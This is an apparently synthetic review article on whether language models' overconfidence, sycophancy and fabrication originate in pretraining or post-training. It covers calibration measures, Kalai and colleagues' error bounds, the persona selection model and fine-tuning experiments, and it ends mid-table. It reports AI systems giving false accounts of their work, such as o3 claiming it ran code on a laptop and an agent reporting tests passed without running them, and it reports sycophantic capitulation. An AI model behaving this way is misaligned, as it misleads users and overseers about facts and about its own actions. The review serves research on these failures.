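# Whether language models' overconfidence, agreement and fabrication come from pretraining or from post-training

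## Three kinds of overclaiming and the training stages that could cause them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Developers train such networks in several stages to make assistants like ChatGPT, and these assistants often assert more than their knowledge or their work supports. This overclaiming includes overconfidence, sycophancy and fabrication. Researchers disagree about whether these behaviors come from the text from which the network first learned language or from what developers taught or rewarded afterwards.

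A language model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy across many answers. If a model gives a 95% probability to the wrong name for the director of a little-known film, that single error is little evidence of overconfidence, because one in twenty answers at 95% should be wrong. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 factual questions to an assistant version of the open model Mistral-7B. About a quarter of the answers to which it gave a probability of 95% or higher were wrong.

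Sycophancy means moving toward a user's view without new evidence. In one form, called capitulation, the model changes an answer it has already given because the user objects. For example, a model correctly picks option C on a multiple-choice question, the user replies "Are you sure?", and the model switches to B. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies in which such pushback led chat models to drop a correct answer on 10% to 80% of items. In the other form, deference, the prompt already contains a claim ("I think the answer is B"), and the model's answer follows it.

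A raw count of changed answers exaggerates capitulation, because models can also change their answers without pressure. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) wrote a verdict into a conversation as the assistant's first answer and followed it with a neutral remark from the user. One checkpoint (a copy of a model's weights saved during training) abandoned the verdict with a mean probability of 0.46. Huang and Cai therefore count only the increase in abandonment under pressure.

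Fabrication means presenting false facts, sources or reports of actions as real. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. DeepSeek's answer was "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Llama's was a different title, at MIT in 2007. No model got the title or the year right. A coding agent also fabricates when it reports that tests passed without having run any.

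The behaviors overlap, since an invented date given with 95% confidence is both a fabrication and overconfident, but a model can also fabricate without being overconfident. If a birthday appears nowhere in the training text, a model that assigns equal probability to every day of the year is perfectly calibrated, yet any date it gives will almost certainly be false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, base their theory of fabrication on calibrated predictors like this one. Finding the training stage where overconfidence starts therefore does not settle which stage causes fabrication.

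### From raw text to a released assistant

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard training recipe as pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimization. Some developers add further steps. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published the data and checkpoints for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes what went into each one.

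In pretraining, the network processes a large amount of text. For Olmo 3 this was about 5.9 trillion tokens, most of them from web pages and the rest mainly from academic PDFs and code. Training adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the text, and the penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of that probability. Whether a sentence is true affects training only through what the corpus contains, so predicting a common false sentence well reduces the penalty as much as predicting a true one.

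Mid-training is a late phase of pretraining that keeps the same objective but uses selected data. Olmo 3's 100 billion mid-training tokens include about 14% synthetic questions and answers, 8% worked reasoning and 6% instruction data. About 1.1 billion tokens of the instruction data come from demonstration answers used to train an earlier assistant, Tülu 3. A base model is one that has only been trained to predict text and has had no assistant training, but in a base model like this, that text included many assistant-style answers. If the model agrees with users, ordinary web text may not be the reason.

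Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first stage meant specifically to produce an assistant. It trains the model on prompts paired with example answers, rewarding a high probability for each token of the answer. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.3 million such examples. Other language models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated many of the answers, so the new model could have learned their tendencies as well as their solutions.

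Preference optimization trains a model toward answers that people or models preferred. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on preference judgments, then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and uses pairs of answers, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The word "preference" can mislead, because some pairs are made without anyone comparing the answers. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the chosen answers came from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected ones from a much weaker model in the same family, Qwen3 0.6B. If sycophancy rose after training on such pairs, that would be poor evidence that human raters' liking for flattery caused it.

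Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces a judgment with an automatic check. The mathematics checker for Olmo 3 returns 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Training then takes several attempts at the same problem and subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets +0.75 and every other attempt gets −0.25. An abstention (declining to answer, or admitting ignorance) gets the same −0.25 as a wrong guess. Ettinger and colleagues also included open-ended chat prompts in this stage of Olmo 3's training, and a judge model scores the responses to those between 0 and 1.

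Deployment settings can affect a model's behavior without changing its weights. They include the standing instructions that a company places before each conversation, the randomness used in picking tokens, and the chat template, which is the markup that labels text as the user's or the assistant's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ran six open assistants with and without the template. In all six, the token probabilities matched accuracy less well with the template in place.

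Developers also have to choose which version of a model to release. Ettinger and colleagues shortlisted SFT checkpoints by benchmark scores, then tried them on informal "vibe-test" questions. Choices like these create incentives because they reward some habits over others. An incentive here is anything that post-training, grading or product selection rewards, whether or not anyone intended it. A disposition, by contrast, is a tendency the model already has when pretraining ends.

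### Calibration and its measurement

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines a model as calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers and is separate from accuracy. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer with 70% confidence.

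The usual summary figure is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Ten answers are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
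|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 |
| 75% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0 | 0.4 × 0 = 0 |
| 55% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 |

The ECE is 0.19, and nearly all of it comes from the four answers at 95%. ECE alone doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, because the formula ignores the sign of each gap. It also depends on the choice of bins. A model that gave 60% confidence to all ten answers would have an ECE of zero, since six of the ten are right, but its confidence scores wouldn't help the user tell which six.

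### Three readings of confidence

ECE needs a confidence score for each answer, and researchers obtain that score in different ways. One way is to use the token probabilities that the network outputs. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks as answers get longer, so Huang and colleagues use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. For an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.96 and 0.91, the geometric mean is about 0.95, but the probability of the full answer is only 0.86. A study that uses the geometric mean would report the model as 95% confident in this answer.

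A second way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and see how often they agree. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, they got three different wrong dates. Each answer looked certain by itself, but the differences between them showed that the model was guessing. This method can miss errors that a model repeats consistently, however. Huang and colleagues drew ten further samples for each of the assistants' confident errors and found that 68% of those errors were stable, meaning the same false name came back.

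Instead of these two, users mostly see hedges, refusals and confidence stated in words, as a percentage or a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure". Stated confidence may not match token probability. For the assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.11 from the probabilities of the answer options and 0.41 from the percentages the model gave when asked. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite studies in which the stated confidence of instruction-tuned models was sometimes better calibrated than their token probabilities.

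Even two studies that both use token probability can give quite different impressions of what post-training did. For Llama 3.1 8B, Huang and colleagues report that ECE rises about fifteenfold from the base model to the assistant, from 0.018 to 0.262, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report a rise of about two and a half times, from 0.066 to 0.167. Huang and colleagues scored short factual answers, with one number per answer, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored all four options of multiple-choice exam questions.

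### Four meanings of "inherited"

Calling a behavior inherited means claiming that the model had it before post-training. That claim has at least four versions, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

The simplest version of the claim that overclaiming comes from pretraining is that the base model already overclaims, on average, about as often as the assistant made from it. Testing this requires measuring the rate in both models under matching prompts, which is difficult because a base model hasn't been trained in the assistant's role.

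A stricter version requires that the same questions trigger the behavior in both models, so that the base model's results predict the released model's question by question. Huang and Cai followed 741 checkpoints from 30 open training histories and found that a model can yield a great deal before post-training while the questions on which it yields most keep changing from one checkpoint to the next. An auditor who used the base model to identify risky questions would then choose the wrong ones.

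The claim can also be about the model's internal workings. Researchers can test this by finding a direction in the base model's activations that is associated with the behavior, adding it to the released model's activations, and checking whether the behavior increases. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, did this with a sycophancy direction from early in pretraining and found that it still steered the finished assistant. Such a result shows that the direction survives post-training, but separate evidence is needed to show that it drives the assistant's ordinary answers.

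Finally, an inherited behavior might be one that survives a change of post-training. Researchers can test this by training one base model on two different post-training datasets and checking whether the behavior appears in both resulting models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) applies a crossed design of this kind to cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational choice. Biases that come from pretraining should stay consistent when the dataset changes, whereas if instruction data is the source, models that share the data should show similar biases.

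### What depends on the answer

The source of these behaviors affects where developers intervene. A developer who blames the pretraining text will filter or rewrite the corpus, while one who suspects the demonstrations will rewrite those, perhaps adding answers that admit ignorance. Faulty rewards call for different preference pairs or a different reward model, and faulty product metrics call for benchmarks that score abstaining above answering wrongly. Pretraining can take much longer to redo than post-training; the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 47 days to pretrain, including mid-training, and about nine to post-train. Yang and colleagues add that if sycophancy is present before preference optimization begins, developers' choice of training data deserves more of the blame and human preferences less. Developers may not have to fix the stage that caused the problem, though, since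 a later stage may be able to suppress a behavior that an earlier one introduced.

There are four accounts of the cause. The first is that these tendencies come from pretraining, because a network trained on human text picks up its assertive and agreeable manner and will make errors on facts that the text barely covers. The second is that demonstration answers train the model to reply fluently and obligingly whether or not it has learned the facts. The third is that people prefer answers that agree with them and sound sure, and reward models score such answers higher, so optimizing for these preferences produces more agreement and more confidence. The fourth is that scoring rules and product decisions favor guessing and flattery, through benchmarks that give an abstention the same zero as an error and companies that select models by such scores or by user engagement. These accounts can be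 combined. Kalai and colleagues use the first to explain why fabrication arises and the fourth to explain why it persists.

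## The case that pretraining is the source

Models sometimes repeat false things people have written, but Kalai and colleagues argued in their 2025 preprint that pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in the corpus were true.

The claim that pretraining causes errors needs a proof because some language models never make an error. Examples are a model that answers "I don't know" to everything and one that only recites documents from an error-free corpus. But both are poor at predicting new text, and pretraining trains models to predict text well. The question is therefore which errors a good predictor has to make.

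### Generating valid text and recognizing it

The proof divides all plausible texts into a set of valid texts, V, and a set of errors, E, which contain |V| and |E| texts respectively. The corpus contains only valid texts. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a text sampled from the model is in E.

Now consider a test of recognizing valid text. Half of the items come from the corpus distribution, half are errors picked at random, and the task is to label each item valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test if one labels a text valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues write err_iiv (for "is it valid") for the share of labels that this method gets wrong, and they prove that

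err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The term δ measures a kind of calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to all texts above the 1/|E| threshold and those texts' share of the corpus distribution.

The factor of 2 follows from what each kind of wrong label implies about the model's probabilities. If an error is labeled "valid", the model gave it a probability above 1/|E|, but it makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If a valid text is labeled "invalid", the model gave it a probability of at most 1/|E|. All such texts together have at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability, even if they make up a large part of the corpus. But a calibrated model must give the texts at or below this threshold about as much total probability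 as they have in the corpus, so the rest of that probability goes to errors.

A question about one person's birthday shows the size of these terms. Suppose the corpus always answers birthday questions but never mentions this person. The best a predictor can do is give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong answers, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date's probability falls just below it. The labeling method therefore rejects every date, including the right one, which makes err_iiv one half. There are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

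The argument depends on δ being small after pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect that. Suppose the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold are multiplied by some factor, and then all probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. At a factor of one, the slope of the training loss with respect to that factor has exactly the size of δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in the factor would lower the loss, and training should make that adjustment as long as the network is flexible enough. Having a small δ is a weak requirement, since even a model that had learned nothing and gave every text the same probability would meet it.

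### Facts that appear only once

The best-known consequence concerns facts that follow no pattern. In the idealized setting that Kalai and colleagues use, each question has one right answer, chosen at random, so that knowing other facts doesn't help. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the corpus answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

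err ≥ sr − 2/(wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training corpus, the model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Correction terms lower this minimum, and they lower it more when the corpus is smaller. With perfect calibration, the minimum is 18% for 100 million examples and about 8% for one million.

The number of facts that appear only once in the training data helps predict a model's errors because it indicates how much the data has missed. Kalai and colleagues' proof uses an estimator devised by Alan Turing to make this connection. Suppose someone reads 1,000 random mentions of birthdays and finds that 200 of them concern people who come up only once. The chance that the next mention concerns someone who hasn't come up at all is then roughly 20%. The model has to guess the birthdays of those unseen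 people, though it may remember many of the once-seen birthdays perfectly well. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model's error rate can get close to the lower bound, so the bound is nearly exact for facts like these.

The result fits the familiar observation that models rarely get country capitals wrong, since these appear often in training data, but struggle with a date that appeared in only one obituary. Kalai and colleagues report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relationship between fabrication, calibration and facts seen only once.

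Invented references fit this argument less well, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Authors publicize their work, so a typical article is listed on a personal page, in a CV and in other articles' bibliographies. Few references should therefore appear only once in the corpus, yet made-up references are a prominent kind of fabrication. Kalai and colleagues' explanation is that the network stores such facts less reliably than a database of titles would. The general bound allows for this, because err_iiv can be high when the information is in the corpus but the model represents it badly. Their simplest example is a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the two before it. The pronoun that determines whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow "completely out of" is too far back for the model to use, so it errs at least half the time on such a pair.

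Most of the simplifying assumptions make the bound cautious. Real corpora contain falsehoods, users ask questions unlike those in the corpus, and people can write one fact in many ways, all of which should add errors. The assumption that facts are random has the opposite effect. A person's name and career give clues to where and when they were born, so a model can often do better than chance on a fact it has never seen. The singleton rate therefore predicts errors about birthdays better than errors about facts that follow some pattern.

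### Errors that aren't overconfident

A model can escape the bound by abstaining. If it answers "I don't know" to the birthday question, it puts all its probability on a response that never follows that question in the corpus, so δ equals one and the bound falls below zero. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It would never fabricate, but it would be a terrible model of human text. They conclude that fabrication is inevitable only for base models, and in their summary for OpenAI they reject the common claim that it is inevitable in general. Post-training could remove these errors, so they turn to grading to explain why released models still make them.

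A model is usually called "calibrated" when its confidence matches its accuracy, which expected calibration error measures. Here the term means that the model's output matches the corpus, and δ measures the mismatch. An assistant that answered only what it knew, with full confidence, would have no expected calibration error on its answers but a large δ.

A more serious problem is that the argument predicts errors but not overconfidence. The birthday guesser is calibrated, and if asked ten times it would usually give ten different dates. But the assistants that Huang and colleagues tested mostly repeated their confident errors, which the bound gives no reason to expect. If anything, the argument counts against pretraining as the source of overconfident token probabilities, since it assumes that pretraining pushes those probabilities toward the right values.

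Defenders of the pretraining account can reply that users see only one sampled answer, without its probability. "He was born on 21 August" reads the same whether the model gave that date a probability of 1/365 or nearly 1. The bound covers false statements of this sort, made without a hedge, but explaining why the model writes them in such an assured tone requires a different argument.

### Confidence and agreement as good prediction

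The argument is that pretraining teaches models to imitate how people write. People who don't know when someone was born seldom write a sentence about it. They leave the date out, or look it up and state it without hedging. A model trained on such text learns that sentences about birthdays contain definite dates, and it reproduces the style without the knowledge that justified it. On this view, base models rarely write "I don't know" because people rarely write it. That premise is plausible, but it needs support from a count of such phrases in real corpora.

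Kalai and colleagues show that adding more admissions of ignorance to the corpus wouldn't solve the problem, because their bound holds however many the corpus contains. Suppose that half of all questions about obscure birthdays were answered "I don't know". A good predictor would learn to abstain half the time and otherwise name a date, which would almost always be wrong. In the corpus, "I don't know" marks a gap in the writer's knowledge, and next-token prediction does little to make the model connect the phrase with gaps in what it has learned. The scarcity of such phrases therefore can't be the whole explanation.

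Imitation could also explain sycophancy. A text with a particular slant usually continues with the same slant. If a document opens with a man describing his conservative upbringing and then raises a question about gun laws, a conservative answer is more likely to follow, because people write for audiences and join forums that share their views. A base model that gives the conservative answer is therefore predicting the text well, without any aim of pleasing the reader.

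The training loss rewards a model for predicting that a document will keep the slant of its opening. Suppose the continuation shares that slant in 80% of documents. A model that gives the matching answer a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50, while a neutral model that gives both answers 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Pretraining therefore penalizes neutrality wherever the context carries information about the writer. Early opinion tests supported this reading, since some large base models matched the views of the user described in the prompt.

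The argument works best for opinions, where the model has little to go on except the context. It is weaker for facts. A wrong answer in a forum post often draws a correction, so the likely continuation depends on the kind of document, and a well-informed model has other evidence about which answer will come next. Pretraining could teach a model either to give in when challenged or to keep its answer. When a teacher asks "Are you sure?", the pupil has often made a mistake, and a model trained on many such conversations might reasonably treat the question as evidence of one. But people also defend correct answers in writing, and we would have to measure how often people in pretraining text give in when challenged.

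Some apparent agreement may also have nothing to do with the user. Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, found that every model they tested favored whichever answer came last in the prompt. This bias and the tendency to agree strengthened each other, so models sided with the user most when the user's opinion came last. *Towards a science of evals for sycophancy* describes a related repetition bias, in which a model gives an answer because it has already appeared in the prompt. Habits like these could easily come from pretraining, since words in a text tend to recur. But if a base model repeats "B" because it was the last option in the prompt, that doesn't show that the model defers to people. A test supports the imitation account of sycophancy only if it varies both who holds the opinion and where the opinion appears in the prompt.

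### The assistant as a character from pretraining

In a broader version of the imitation argument, the whole assistant comes from pretraining. An early step toward this view was the 2023 "superficial alignment" hypothesis that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it the style and format for talking to users. Later writers extended the idea from the assistant's abilities to its personality.

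nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, a long essay by a pseudonymous writer, described the assistant as a character that developers had barely specified. The first base models had read no transcripts of helpful AI chatbots, because none existed, and had to work out from a thin description how such a being would talk. In a comment on *the void*, nostalgebraist suggested that most of the notable traits of today's assistants either go back to some early human choice, perhaps a thoughtless one, or come from models filling in what nobody specified. If the description says "helpful" and leaves out how the character behaves when it doesn't know something, the model might fill the gap with the manner of a forum expert or an eager shop assistant.

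Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three Anthropic researchers, give the most developed version of this view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a network learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and that post-training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's shorter companion piece, *Persona selection model*, adds that human-like behavior appears to be the default and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that didn't behave this way.

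Some of the evidence for pretraining concerns fabrication. OpenAI's o3 sometimes told users that it had run code on its own MacBook Pro, and it even described making mistakes while copying a number by hand. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The outfit probably came from the human writing used in pretraining, since a reward is unlikely to have favored such a detail. The o3 case is less clear. Pretraining can explain why the model mentioned a laptop, but a reward for answers that look well checked might explain why it claimed to have run the code at all. For sycophancy, Marks and colleagues cite internal features that are active when people flatter each other in ordinary text, and that make an assistant flatter users when researchers amplify them.

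On this account, each training example makes the assistant more like the sort of person who would give that answer to that prompt. Suppose a developer wants to keep the assistant's standing instructions secret. Marks and colleagues predict that training it to say it doesn't know them would make it more willing to lie elsewhere, but training it to say it can't share them would not. By the same reasoning, rewarding a single bluff could make the assistant bluff more in general.

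In the strictest version of this argument, fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating. Each training answer multiplies the odds between two characters by how many times more likely one is to give that answer than the other. Suppose a base model's odds are 4 to 1 in favor of an agreeable adviser over a candid one, and each training answer is twice as likely to come from the candid one. After ten such answers, the odds are 256 to 1 in favor of the candid adviser.

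In a reply to nostalgebraist, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, raised an objection of this kind to the worry that stories about dangerous AI in the corpus would make models dangerous. He estimated that in a toy model with one good and one bad persona, such text might shift their relative weight by a couple of bits, and wrote that "those priors get massively swamped by post-training". The objection applies equally to agreeable or boastful characters, and it is strong wherever post-training strongly favors one character over another. But some training examples don't favor either. A correct answer to an easy geography question is just as likely from an agreeable adviser as from a candid one, so a million such answers would leave the odds at 4 to 1. The pretraining account is most plausible for situations that the post-training examples don't cover, such as a question that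 the model can't answer or a user who is confidently wrong.

Some experimental evidence suggests that pretraining still affects a model's behavior after post-training. Marks and colleagues report that when Tice and colleagues raised the share of pretraining text describing AI systems behaving badly, the finished assistants behaved worse, and that they behaved better with more descriptions of good behavior. These experiments concerned good and bad conduct, so it would take a similar experiment with text about flattery or bluffing to know whether the result extends to those behaviors.

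Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict Bayesian version claims too much. In one experiment, a prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip would decide between a task it tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, then let it continue the user's text. The model predicted the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Across many variants of the prompt, its base model typically gave the two sides about equal chances. Post-training had thus created a bias that affected even the user's text. They also cite studies that found a small number of internal features only in post-trained models. Some of these features are tied to refusals and to responses to false information, so correcting a mistaken user may depend partly on features that pretraining doesn't provide.

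The account is also hard to test. Its defenders count an assistant's human-like behavior as evidence for a human-like character. When the assistant does something no person would do, such as insisting that 3 + 5 = 8 is incorrect and then apologizing, they suggest that the network is portraying the character badly. Both explanations may be right, but together they leave few observations that could count against the account.

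Marks and colleagues raise a possibility that makes sycophancy especially hard to attribute to one stage. If a company trains its assistant to keep users engaged, the network might learn a simple routine for switching to whichever character the current user finds most engaging. Every character would come from pretraining, and none would have engagement as its goal, but the reward would determine which one the user met. If that character were a flatterer, the flattery would come from pretraining, but users would see so much of it because of post-training.

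Newer corpora also make the source harder to identify, because they contain a great deal of text by and about earlier chatbots. Marks and colleagues think this text already influences the characters that current assistants adopt. A new base model could therefore tend to agree with users because it was pretrained on thousands of conversations in which ChatGPT agreed with them. It would have this tendency before its own post-training began, even if the rewards used to train an earlier model had created it.

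## The case that demonstration answers are the source

Demonstration answers, written by people or stronger models, often contain information that the model being trained lacks. Supervised fine-tuning still raises the probability of these answers, without showing where the writer got the information. On this account, the model learns to answer as a well-informed writer would, even on questions where it lacks the information.

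### Imitating someone who knows more

Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, described this problem. Behavior cloning means training a model to reproduce a demonstrator's responses. Suppose a travel agent books a flight from Boston without asking, because the client mentioned Boston in an earlier phone call. A model trained on the written transcripts sees the booking but not the call. If 30% of clients leave from Boston, the best imitation is to book from Boston 30% of the time, also without asking. The model guesses the missing fact and acts as confidently as if it had been given the fact. When the demonstrator instead has less information than the model, the model asks for information it doesn't need.

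Gao's examples were GPT-2 and GPT-3, so the argument also applies to pretraining. Fine-tuning adds a concentrated set of questions that typically get direct answers.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the idea to fine-tuning in a 2023 talk that The Decoder reported. He compared a model's knowledge to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers from it. If the training data pairs "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with "Sci-Fi", and the model already has that fact, it learns to answer from the facts it has. If the data pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with "Solo", and the model has never encountered the film, it learns to give a name without having the fact. This encourages fabrication even though the training answer is true. The people who write the answers can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts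 the model has. Schulman also predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would fabricate more often, since ChatGPT has more knowledge than they do.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument: a model trained on an answer it doesn't know might memorize that one answer, which does no harm, or it might generalize and learn to make things up. Some readers objected in the comments that ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights, so the model may just learn the new fact. Testing that objection required an experiment. Readers also pointed to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, where fine-tuned models hallucinated less than base models. That measurement covered tasks such as summarization, where the prompt supplies the facts, so it doesn't test an argument about answering from memory.

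### Training on unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran an experiment on a base version of Google's PaLM 2-S, using short factual questions. To find out what the model knew, they put each question in ten prompts, each with a different set of four worked examples, and collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

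The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on separate development questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the data), when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. At that point, removing the unknown facts from the data made almost no difference. After 50 epochs the model had learned everything, and the unknown facts had lowered its accuracy on the test questions. A simple formula fitted the results well:

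accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ dataset size) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ dataset size)

For a dataset that is half known and half unknown, this gives about 40.6% once the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% once it has learned both.

Training on unknown facts made the model worse even at recalling facts it had known well. Gekhman and colleagues trained one version on unknown facts alone and tested it on facts that the base model had always got right when giving its most likely answer. Accuracy fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs. Unknown facts also hurt accuracy on kinds of question not in the training data, so learning where obscure places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. They think the model had probably learned to produce answers without relying on its knowledge.

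Forgetting is another possible explanation. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which accuracy on facts the model already knew, but that were kept out of the fine-tuning data, peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the new facts were left out. The paper describes the loss as factual forgetting, in which learning new facts damages access to old ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites related evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. These effects could make a model give more wrong answers without teaching it a general habit of bluffing.

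Gekhman and colleagues' main experiment shows that training a model on facts it doesn't know makes its answers less accurate. The experiment can't show whether this training also makes the model more willing to answer, because it used accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination and none of the training answers was an abstention.

It's also unclear how much of this happens in practice. Yang and colleagues list two epochs of SFT for Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 and five for SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, but Gekhman and colleagues saw the harm mostly after more than five epochs. The comparison is rough, since commercial-style datasets are far larger and other models may learn new facts faster. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduces the effect and cites studies that found it beyond quiz questions, in long answers and in individual claims within instruction data. Gekhman and colleagues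 add that Llama 3's developers took such findings into account by matching their fine-tuning examples to what the model already knew.

### What the model learns to say when it doesn't know

A different experiment tests willingness to answer more directly. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, started from the idea that a model has trouble learning the right answer to each unfamiliar question, but can still reduce its training loss by learning what answers to such questions look like in general. They call the result a "blind guess". Formally, it is the single distribution of answers, P, that minimizes the total loss over all unfamiliar training examples:

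P_unf = argmin over P of Σ loss(P, training signal for example *i*)

The sum includes only unfamiliar examples, and P is the same for every question. If the hypothesis is right, changing the answers to unfamiliar training questions should change how the model later answers any unfamiliar question.

Kang and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B. In one fine-tuning dataset of multiple-choice questions, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. The fine-tuned model favored the right letter on familiar test questions, but its predictions moved toward half B and half C as the questions became less familiar.

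They also trained three models on trivia questions. The first was trained on the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it abstained more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but for questions picked regardless of familiarity, and how often it abstained didn't depend on how familiar the question was. Adding "I don't know" answers to the demonstrations therefore helps only if they match the gaps in the model's knowledge.

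Gekhman and colleagues found a similar benefit when they replaced the training answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". The model trained on the original answers responded to every test question and got 43.0% right at the early stopping point. The model trained on the replacements answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to about 22%, and right answers fell from 43% to about 36%.

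These results are causal because the experimenters changed the demonstration answers and held the rest of training fixed. They show that demonstrations can determine whether a model bluffs or abstains, but not that demonstrations create the bluffing, since a base model prompted with a few answered questions will usually answer the next one too.

The same mechanism also operates in reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues repeated the test with a reward of +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options earned −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, and abstained when doing so scored 0. A model that learns to bluff from demonstrations will therefore keep bluffing only if later rewards don't discourage it.

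### Sycophancy from stage to stage

For sycophancy, the main evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who ran three tests on the checkpoints that developers released after each training stage of SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. All three models have public post-training data. Tülu 3 starts from the base model Llama 3.1 8B.

SycEval tests models on factual questions in mathematics and medicine. When the tested model's first answer is right, a language model writes objections that argue for a wrong one, ranging from a plain contradiction to an invented citation. The score is the share of these objections that turn a right answer into a wrong one. Half the objections come after the model's answer and half come before the question, so the score combines cases where the model gives up an answer it has just given with cases where it defers to a claim it saw before the question.

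The second test, by Perez and colleagues, gives the model a user's biography and opinions and has the model choose between two positions. The score is how often the model sides with the user, and 50% is neutral. The third test, ELEPHANT, uses requests for personal advice and scores whether the response validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the problem.

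| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
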